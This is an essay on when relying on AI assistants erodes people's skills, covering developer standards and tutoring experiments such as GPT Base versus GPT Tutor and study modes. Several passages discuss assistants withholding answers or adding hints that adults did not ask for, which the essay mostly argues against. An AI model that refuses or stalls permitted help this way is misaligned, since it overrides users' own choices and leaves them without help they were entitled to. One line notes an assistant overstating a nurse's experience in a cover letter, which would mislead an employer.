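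Suppose the Brazilian nurse in Dublin applies for a new post and has an assistant write her cover letter in English. If the job is mostly bedside care and she speaks English well enough to do it, her prose style has little to do with whether the employer should hire her. Other applicants may have had the same help from an English-speaking friend. If she would spend half of each day writing to patients' families, the employer may reasonably treat the letter as a sample of her writing, and a flawless letter written by an assistant would mislead them. In either case she needs to understand every sentence, because an interviewer may ask about it and the assistant may have overstated her experience, for example by changing "helped to train two new nurses" to "led staff training".

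Ability hardly matters with the condolence note, because few people hope to get good at writing them. A woman whose mother has died would like to know that her friend sat down and thought about her mother. He has done that thinking if he tells the assistant about the summer her mother taught him to gut a fish and asks for help putting the sentences in order, but not if he just asks for eighty warm words. People have long accepted cards with printed verses, but the recipient of one can see that the sender didn't write the verse, and she reads whatever he added by hand.

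A clinician wants forty pages of notes summarized before a patient goes home. She loses no useful skill by not copying out potassium levels herself. But she is responsible if the summary leaves out an allergy, and someone who hasn't read the notes wouldn't notice the omission. Reading all forty pages would use up most of the time she saved. She could check only the allergies and current medicines against the originals, where mistakes would do the most harm, and accept some risk on the rest. A trainee has more to lose by delegating the same summary, because deciding what to leave out may be how she learns what matters in a case. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* mentions recent writing on medical training that raises a similar worry about lost practice.

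### Whose standard should an assistant follow?

An assistant could receive all six requests in almost the same words, with none of the facts that determine whether they are reasonable. Developers therefore have to give it some standard for cases where it can't tell.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* argues that AI systems should "optimize for long-term human capability and autonomy". One reason to do so is that people are bad at noticing a slow loss of ability, and tonight's deadline will nearly always seem more important than an ability they might want in five years. The loss may also affect other people. A junior developer who plans to leave programming in two years may be right, for herself, to delegate every ticket, but if all juniors do the same, firms will run out of people to promote. However, it is hard to decide which abilities to protect. Nobody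 has time to practise everything, so an assistant that tried to protect every ability would be unbearable, and if it protected only some, it would be choosing for the user.

Another proposal is to allow whatever reliance the user would endorse after thinking about it. This lets the café owner know nothing about websites, and it gives the Spanish learner both his sentence in the pharmacy and his exercises afterwards. It fits the way adults treat each other. But an assistant has to guess what the user would endorse, and relying on the assistant may change what the user endorses. A person who hasn't written an argument of her own for five years may sincerely say that she doesn't miss it. Her endorsement doesn't show whether the change is harmless, like no longer being able to saddle a horse, or is the loss that critics have in mind.

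A third possibility is to follow the purpose of whoever set the task. A maths teacher usually knows better than a fourteen-year-old what a worksheet is for. This standard also protects people who rely on marks and certificates. A student who concludes after careful thought that his degree is only a way to get a job would endorse delegating his essays, but a future employer would still have a complaint. However, some teachers set pointless work, nobody sets most adult tasks as exercises, and it isn't obvious that an assistant working for one person should enforce another's purposes.

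Anthropic's test is reflective endorsement. Askell and colleagues write that acceptable forms of reliance are "those that a person would endorse on reflection", and note that someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. They make an exception where Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in the person's interest. This partly addresses the concern for long-term competence, because a person can endorse something that is bad for them. They limit the exception by warning against paternalism and moralising, and by asking Claude to respect people's decisions about their own lives.

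OpenAI's position is similar but leaves more of the reflecting to the user. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the October 2026 revision, names human agency as one of the values behind the document. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Taken alone, that could mean either protecting people's competence or helping them get what they have chosen. The Model Spec passages that Mowshowitz quotes are clearer. OpenAI wants the model to consider how users might respond to information they had overlooked or to a chance to think, and gives the example of someone who might regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this possibility, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction as "a decision the user has already made".

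Suppose a student asks for a complete essay and mentions that it is for a course. Under Anthropic's standard, Claude would have to judge whether she would, on reflection, endorse having it written for her, while OpenAI's model could point out that she might get more from writing it herself and then leave the choice to her. The difference may be small in practice, since Askell and colleagues also tell Claude to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

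Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic makes the task-setter's purpose a general standard for its assistant, but both let task-setters enforce that purpose in products they build. The 2025 Model Spec's chain of command, which Mowshowitz considers fundamentally unchanged, ranks developers' instructions above users'. Anthropic similarly lets businesses that build on Claude restrict what it does for their users. A school with its own homework tutor can therefore have the model withhold solutions, and pupils can't override that by asking, though they can still turn to a general assistant.

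Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have answers that nobody would dispute, so they teach little about hard cases. The same is true of Anthropic's example of the person who wants code and no lesson. The junior developer might send the same message about her first ticket. The assistant might learn from her earlier conversations that she started the job on Monday, but it probably wouldn't learn whether her manager picked that ticket so she would find out where the dates come from.

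## Changing how people ask and what the assistant gives

If an assistant fixes the junior developer's ticket, it may take away practice her manager wanted her to have, but if it answers her with questions, it may waste her afternoon. Teachers face much the same choice when a pupil asks for help. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who worked on geometry tutoring programs, named it the assistance dilemma in 2007. According to LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, giving students little help makes them work things out for themselves, but they may flounder and get frustrated. Giving them a lot of help provides information they wouldn't have found alone, but they may pay less attention and soon forget it. Koedinger and Aleven reviewed experiments with tutoring programs and concluded that the right balance was still an open problem.

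A general assistant has a further difficulty, because it may get the same message from someone who wants to learn and someone who doesn't. For example, "A jacket costs £84 after a 30% discount. What was the original price?" could come from a student revising for a numeracy test, who keeps adding 30% of £84 and getting £109.20, or from a shop assistant who has to put the old price back on the label after a sale. The answer is £120, since £84 is 70% of the original price. The student can get too much help or too little, but the shop assistant can really only get too little, because he isn't trying to practise anything.

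Researchers and companies have tried teaching people to ask differently, limiting what the assistant gives, and letting users choose which kind of help they get.

### Teaching people to ask differently

Long before chatbots, researchers tried to teach students to use the hints in a geometry tutoring program properly. *The Help Tutor*, by Roll, Aleven and McLaren, describes three kinds of support: classroom lessons on seeking help, a program that helped students judge whether they needed help, and another program, the Help Tutor, that commented on how they used help as they worked. Students could ignore these comments, even after clicking through hints too fast to read them. Their use of hints improved, and the improvement lasted for months, but they didn't learn more geometry.

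The Dutch programming class that used Llama 3.1 as a Socratic tutor had a similar result. Valle Torre and colleagues let its 18 students use the chatbot without guidance for six weeks, then gave them a midterm exam. Students who sent a larger share of executive messages tended to get lower grades, with a rank correlation of −0.851, which is unusually strong for a study of people. The share of instrumental messages had almost no relation to grades (−0.052).

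The researchers then held a class discussion about the two kinds of help-seeking and met briefly with each student to look at their messages. Over the next six weeks, the executive share fell significantly among the 14 students with data from both halves of the course (p = 0.036). Before the teaching, students often ran into an error, asked for a fix and pasted it in. Afterwards, they more often got some code working and then asked the chatbot about it before going on.

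The average grade rose only from 7.28 to 7.56 out of 10, which could easily be chance (p = 0.083), though with so small a class the study could have missed a modest benefit. Even a significant rise would have been hard to interpret, because the final exam may have been easier than the midterm and no class without the lesson took both exams. A comparison class of 19 at another school had no midterm and no lesson on asking for help. The share of its messages that were executive fluctuated with no clear trend, students gradually lost interest in the chatbot, and the correlation between executive messages and final grades was only −0.260.

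Two students in the taught class shifted from executive to instrumental requests, with opposite results. Mary had been pasting in errors and asking for solutions, and switched to asking for general algorithms. Her grade rose from 7.30 to 8.65. Sam's messages went from 58% executive to 64% instrumental, but his grade fell from 5.50 to 4.37. Valle Torre and colleagues think he lacked the basics and couldn't learn them in six weeks just by asking better questions.

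These results suggest that much of the −0.851 correlation between executive share and grades probably came from struggling students asking for answers more often. Grades in the class had a typical spread of about two points. If the whole correlation were causal, a student whose executive share fell by half the usual spread between classmates should have gained roughly 0.85 of a grade point (0.851 × 0.5 × 2.0), but the class gained only 0.28. The chatbot also had instructions not to give direct solutions, so many students who asked for one presumably got a question back, and they did badly anyway. Valle Torre and colleagues found the same kind of selection effect for the total number of messages, whose link with grades weakened once they controlled for programming experience, but they didn't report the same adjustment for the executive share.

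The students may also have changed what they typed without changing what they wanted or what they did with the reply. They had just met with a researcher who could read their messages, so they had some reason to write requests that looked good. Neither study shows that their intentions changed. In the geometry tutor, better use of hints may not have been able to help much, since Sale and Muldner found that students learned about as much from hints that gave the answer as from hints that withheld it. The two null results are therefore evidence against the idea that learning depends mainly on the kind of request, but they provide little evidence against the idea that people learn little from answers they never think about.

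### Giving hints instead of answers

Changing the assistant's reply may do more than changing the request. The best-known test is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025). Nearly a thousand pupils at a large Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute maths sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the pupils' grades.

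The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only their textbook and notes. Another also had GPT Base, a chat program that used OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with much longer instructions. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reproduces both programs' instructions. GPT Base was told to tutor the student but also to follow the student's instructions carefully, so it would usually give the answer to anyone who asked. GPT Tutor had to ask for the student's work so far, give as little information as possible at first, and never give the full solution.

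GPT Tutor also had the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes. One problem was to find the line through (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The teachers warned that pupils might think the slope is 2, rather than 2/3, because they see a 2 in front of the x.

The table adds the estimated effect of each program to the average score of pupils without AI, with scores out of 100.

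| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

Pupils with GPT Base did 48% better in practice than those without AI, then 17% worse in the exam. That 17% is about five points out of 100, or a fifth of the typical spread in scores, similar to the loss in the second fractions experiment. Pupils with GPT Tutor did 127% better in practice but almost exactly the same in the exam as those without AI, so they probably learned no more than they would have with a textbook. Bastani and colleagues' margin of error allows for a true effect of GPT Tutor on exam scores between a loss of about three points and a gain of about two.

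Restricting the reply also changed how pupils asked. Those with GPT Base most often typed "What is the answer?" or something like it, and all but a small fraction of their conversations contained a request for the answer or a pasted question. Conversations with neither were much more common among pupils with GPT Tutor. Over the four sessions, these pupils increasingly sent their own attempts and asked for help with them, although nobody had taught them to. This makes sense, since GPT Tutor wouldn't give them the answer if they asked for it.

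GPT Base and GPT Tutor differed in accuracy as well as in whether they gave answers. When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time, and most of its mistakes were errors of reasoning. GPT Tutor, which had been given the solutions, rarely made mistakes. GPT Base's pupils may therefore have done worse because its mistakes misled them rather than because it gave them answers.

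The researchers think it unlikely that GPT Base's wrong reasoning misled pupils, because pupils didn't do especially badly on exam problems that matched the practice problems it reasoned about worst. Pupils also copied its arithmetic mistakes about as often as its reasoning mistakes, though arithmetic mistakes should have been easier to spot, which suggests that many weren't reading the solutions. But in the same analysis, the loss on problems that GPT Base always got right was 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. The evidence that answers alone caused the harm is good, but weaker than the evidence for the headline result. Today's assistants would make few mistakes on such problems, so repeating the experiment with one could distinguish the two explanations much better.

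Hints have not always done better than answers. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) cites a programming experiment by Bassner and colleagues that compared a hint-based tutor, unrestricted ChatGPT and no AI in a 90-minute exercise. Students with either kind of AI scored higher on the exercise than students without AI, but neither group gained significantly more knowledge or understood code significantly better.

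Pupils in the Turkish experiment couldn't tell how much they had learned. Those who had used GPT Base didn't think they had done worse in the exam, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better, but they hadn't. A pupil who chose between the programs by how much she felt she was learning would have had no reason to avoid GPT Base.

### Help with proofs

Chen and colleagues studied a longer and more ordinary use of AI, in a university course on writing mathematical proofs. They randomly assigned 75 students to get early access to two AI tools and another 78 to wait until after the second midterm. One tool was a chatbot instructed to offer hints and questions instead of complete steps. The other commented on proofs, but only after a student submitted an attempt.

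During the weeks when only one group had the tools, its homework scores were 2.56 points higher, adjusted for earlier homework. Everyone took the exam without AI, and its problems were of the same type as the homework, so it was a reasonable test of what students had learned from the homework. The early group averaged 69.95 and the other group 71.52. Adjusted for the first midterm, the group that got the tools later scored 2.47 points higher, but the difference could be due to chance. Better homework didn't lead to better exam results, even though both tools were designed to limit the help they gave.

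When everyone later had both tools, each extra 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with a score about three points lower on the next exam, after adjustment for students' previous exam score and confidence. Students who asked for more comments on proofs scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues recommend against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor and suggest tools that ask students for an attempt first.

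This evidence for that advice is fairly weak, though the advice may be good. Students chose which tool to use and how much, and less confident students used both more. At the same exam score, a student who was one point more confident on a seven-point scale sent 39% fewer messages to the chatbot. The early group got both tools at the same time, so the random assignment can't show which one was better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge these limits and propose a trial that would randomly assign students to get answers, hints or comments on their attempts, all from the same model.

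Their conversations also show how an instruction to withhold answers can fail. One student replied to the chatbot's guiding questions with "I don't know, tell me" and then "Tell me the answer", and got the next step each time. The chatbot kept asking for explanations while giving the proof one line at a time, much as older tutoring systems gave the answer to students who clicked through to the bottom-out hint.

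Another student asked for help the way a teacher would want, by showing her steps and asking what was wrong. She was counting the five-card hands with exactly two Jacks. She had chosen two Jacks, then three different ranks for the other cards, then a suit for each, which gives 6 × 220 × 64 = 84,480 hands. The right answer is 103,776, because her method leaves out hands in which some of the other cards share a rank, such as two Jacks, two kings and a five. The chatbot withheld the solution and asked her a question, as instructed, but it also told her that she was counting some hands more than once, which sent her looking for the wrong mistake.

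A request for an answer could also be harmless. One student usually solved the main homework problems before using the system. He had no homework left to avoid when he asked it about a bonus problem from the week before because he hadn't understood it.

### Study modes

Companies that sell assistants to the general public can't assume that their users are pupils, so they have mostly let users choose between guidance and finished answers. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025) describes it as asking guiding questions suited to the student's aims and level. It was available to free users from the start, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Study Mode for ChatGPT*. It is mainly a set of extra instructions to the model, which OpenAI wrote with teachers and researchers, so it resembles GPT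 Tutor without the worked solutions and the teachers' notes on each problem.

Google followed eight days later with Guided Learning for its assistant, Gemini. The mode uses LearnLM, a family of models that Google trained for teaching. Tech & Learning's *Gemini’s Guided Learning Mode From Google AI*, updated in July 2026, describes the mode as free. In 2025, Anthropic introduced a learning mode for Claude that also relies on questions.

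Maginative's *Google Launches Guided Learning for Gemini, Joining the AI Tutor Arms Race* notes that students can simply switch from these modes back to direct answers. A student who turns on study mode in the afternoon may turn it off late at night when the homework is due. The standard version is always one click away, and Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT’s Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) reports that even OpenAI's team accepts that people can use it as an "answer machine". The students most likely to leave study mode on are probably those who would have read the explanations anyway.

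The trials so far don't show whether students learn more from an AI that asks questions than from one that gives answers. In OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), more than 300 college students prepared for exams in microeconomics and neuroscience. Some used one of two versions of study mode, while others used sources such as Google Search and YouTube, without AI summaries. Students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. There was no clear difference in neuroscience, though some students lost study time to technical problems. No group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the microeconomics result could come from having an AI explain the material, whether or not it withholds answers. In Contractor and Reyes's study, undergraduates given ordinary AI tools also did better on unaided tests.

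Google ran a larger trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes, reported in *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). Half the classes used Guided Learning in some of their lessons for about two months, and the others had ordinary lessons. Pupils in the Guided Learning classes improved by 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Only 5.0% of their conversations were mainly attempts to get direct answers, and 2.1% of Gemini's messages gave solutions.

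However, teachers chose the mode for these pupils. They also set the goals, wrote opening questions, put pupils in pairs and led a discussion afterwards. Most of the usual reasons to ask for an answer, such as homework due in the morning, were missing. Google says the teachers mattered as much as the software. The comparison classes had no AI, so again the trial can't separate the benefit of questions from the benefit of having Gemini.

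Pupils who started out stronger in maths gained more. Google estimates that a pupil one standard deviation above the average would gain about 0.45 standard deviations, while a pupil one standard deviation below it would gain only about 0.06. Google suspects that motivation and difficulty with reading or computers held weaker pupils back. A mode that answers questions with more questions is hard to use for pupils who read slowly.

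OpenAI is also building the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite to score whether ChatGPT supports learning. Programs pick out moments in a conversation when someone is learning, then score whether the person reached their goal and whether the exchange followed good teaching practice. The suite also tracks the same person's persistence and planning over time. OpenAI is testing it with the University of Tartu and a Stanford research group on nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* expresses suspicion of a company that invents a new measure after mixed results on the old one.

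GPT Tutor's conversations would probably have scored well for teaching practice, since it asked for pupils' work and gave hints in small steps, yet its pupils did no better in the exam than those with a textbook. Scores for conversations therefore need checking against what people can do afterwards, and OpenAI says the suite can include exam results where schools provide them. It would also make little sense to apply teaching scores to everyone, because an AI that replied "£120" to the shop assistant would get a low mark for giving exactly what was needed.

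### Withholding answers from adults

Overriding a person's choice for their own good is paternalism. Few people object when teachers do this to children, but an AI assistant that gives the shop assistant a lesson on percentages he didn't ask for imposes a view of what he ought to want. At launch, OpenAI said in *Introducing study mode* that it planned to train the behaviour directly into its main models once it knew what worked. There is little to object to if this only makes ChatGPT better at teaching people who want to learn, but the objection to paternalism applies in full if it makes ChatGPT slower to answer everyone else.

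The objection is also practical, because whoever withholds the help may be wrong about what is good for the person. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study an economics text for a test. Some had an AI tutor throughout, some had to read alone for ten minutes before they got it, and some never had it. The researchers expected that making students read first would help, but students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those without it, while those who had to wait scored only 0.13 higher, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two tutor groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). Students who had waited sent a burst of long messages as soon as they got the tutor, which Fischer and colleagues think interrupted their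 studying.

Withholding an answer isn't paternalistic when the person has asked the assistant to do so, for example by turning on study mode. A harder case is the student who turns it on and then types "just tell me". The assistant could reasonably offer one more hint, but an adult who asks again has changed her mind, as she is entitled to do.

When nobody has chosen a mode, an assistant can help the learner in several ways without delaying the delegator. The table applies each one to the jacket question.

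| Policy | The student | The shop assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Just answer | Gets £120, and still doesn't know why £109.20 was wrong | Gets £120 and prints the label |
| Teach people to ask | Sends her £109.20, asks what went wrong, and learns that the 30% came off the original price | Sends the same message as before and gets £120 |
| Give only hints | Gets a question about what percentage of the price is left, says 70%, and divides 84 by 0.7 | Gets the same question, types "just tell me" twice, and tries another assistant |
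| Offer a study mode | Gets the hints if she turned the mode on | Never turned it on, so he gets £120 |
| Ask about the goal | Says she is revising and gets the hints | Says it's for a label and gets £120 one message later |
| Answer, then explain | Gets £120 and a line explaining that £84 is 70% of the old price, which may show her the mistake if she reads it | Gets £120 and skips the line |
| Invite reasoning, and answer if there is none | Sends her £109.20 and gets a correction of that mistake | Replies that he hasn't tried it and gets £120 |

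Asking people about their goal wastes less time than guessing it. Suppose a lesson on percentages would save each learner 15 minutes later on, and hints would take up two minutes of each delegator's time. If two of every 17 people who send the message are learners, giving everyone hints wastes as much time as it saves, 30 minutes. With fewer learners, hints waste more time than they save. Asking all 17 what they want takes perhaps ten seconds each, or less than three minutes in total. But people would soon tire of the question if it came with every request, and their answers may be unreliable. A student in a hurry will say the answer is for a label to avoid the hints. Most of the German ninth graders who used a maths tutor said they wanted it to check their understanding, but they seldom asked it to.

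Giving the answer and then explaining it hardly inconveniences the delegator, so it is the easiest policy to defend against the charge of paternalism. The learner may also benefit from seeing the answer, as people did from seeing finished cover letters, but she can skip the explanation. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people were more likely to believe wrong answers when they came with confident explanations, which is a reason not to attach such an explanation to every answer.

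Inviting the user to share her own reasoning could help a learner most, because it shows the assistant what she has misunderstood. If she gives the wrong answer of £109.20, the assistant can tell that she added 30% to £84, which the question alone wouldn't reveal. Replays of Othello players' messages showed that wording changes the reply, so a student who includes her working may also get a more useful one. The evidence that this leads to more learning is promising but indirect, since it comes from Othello players who chose to think aloud and novice programmers who had to explain the AI's code before using it. Users can easily decline the invitation, and those who do may include both the shop assistant and the students who most need the practice.

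The trial that Chen and colleagues propose would resolve many questions about learners. Researchers seeking a policy for general assistants would also have to include adults who only want the answer, and record how long they wait and how many give up under each policy.
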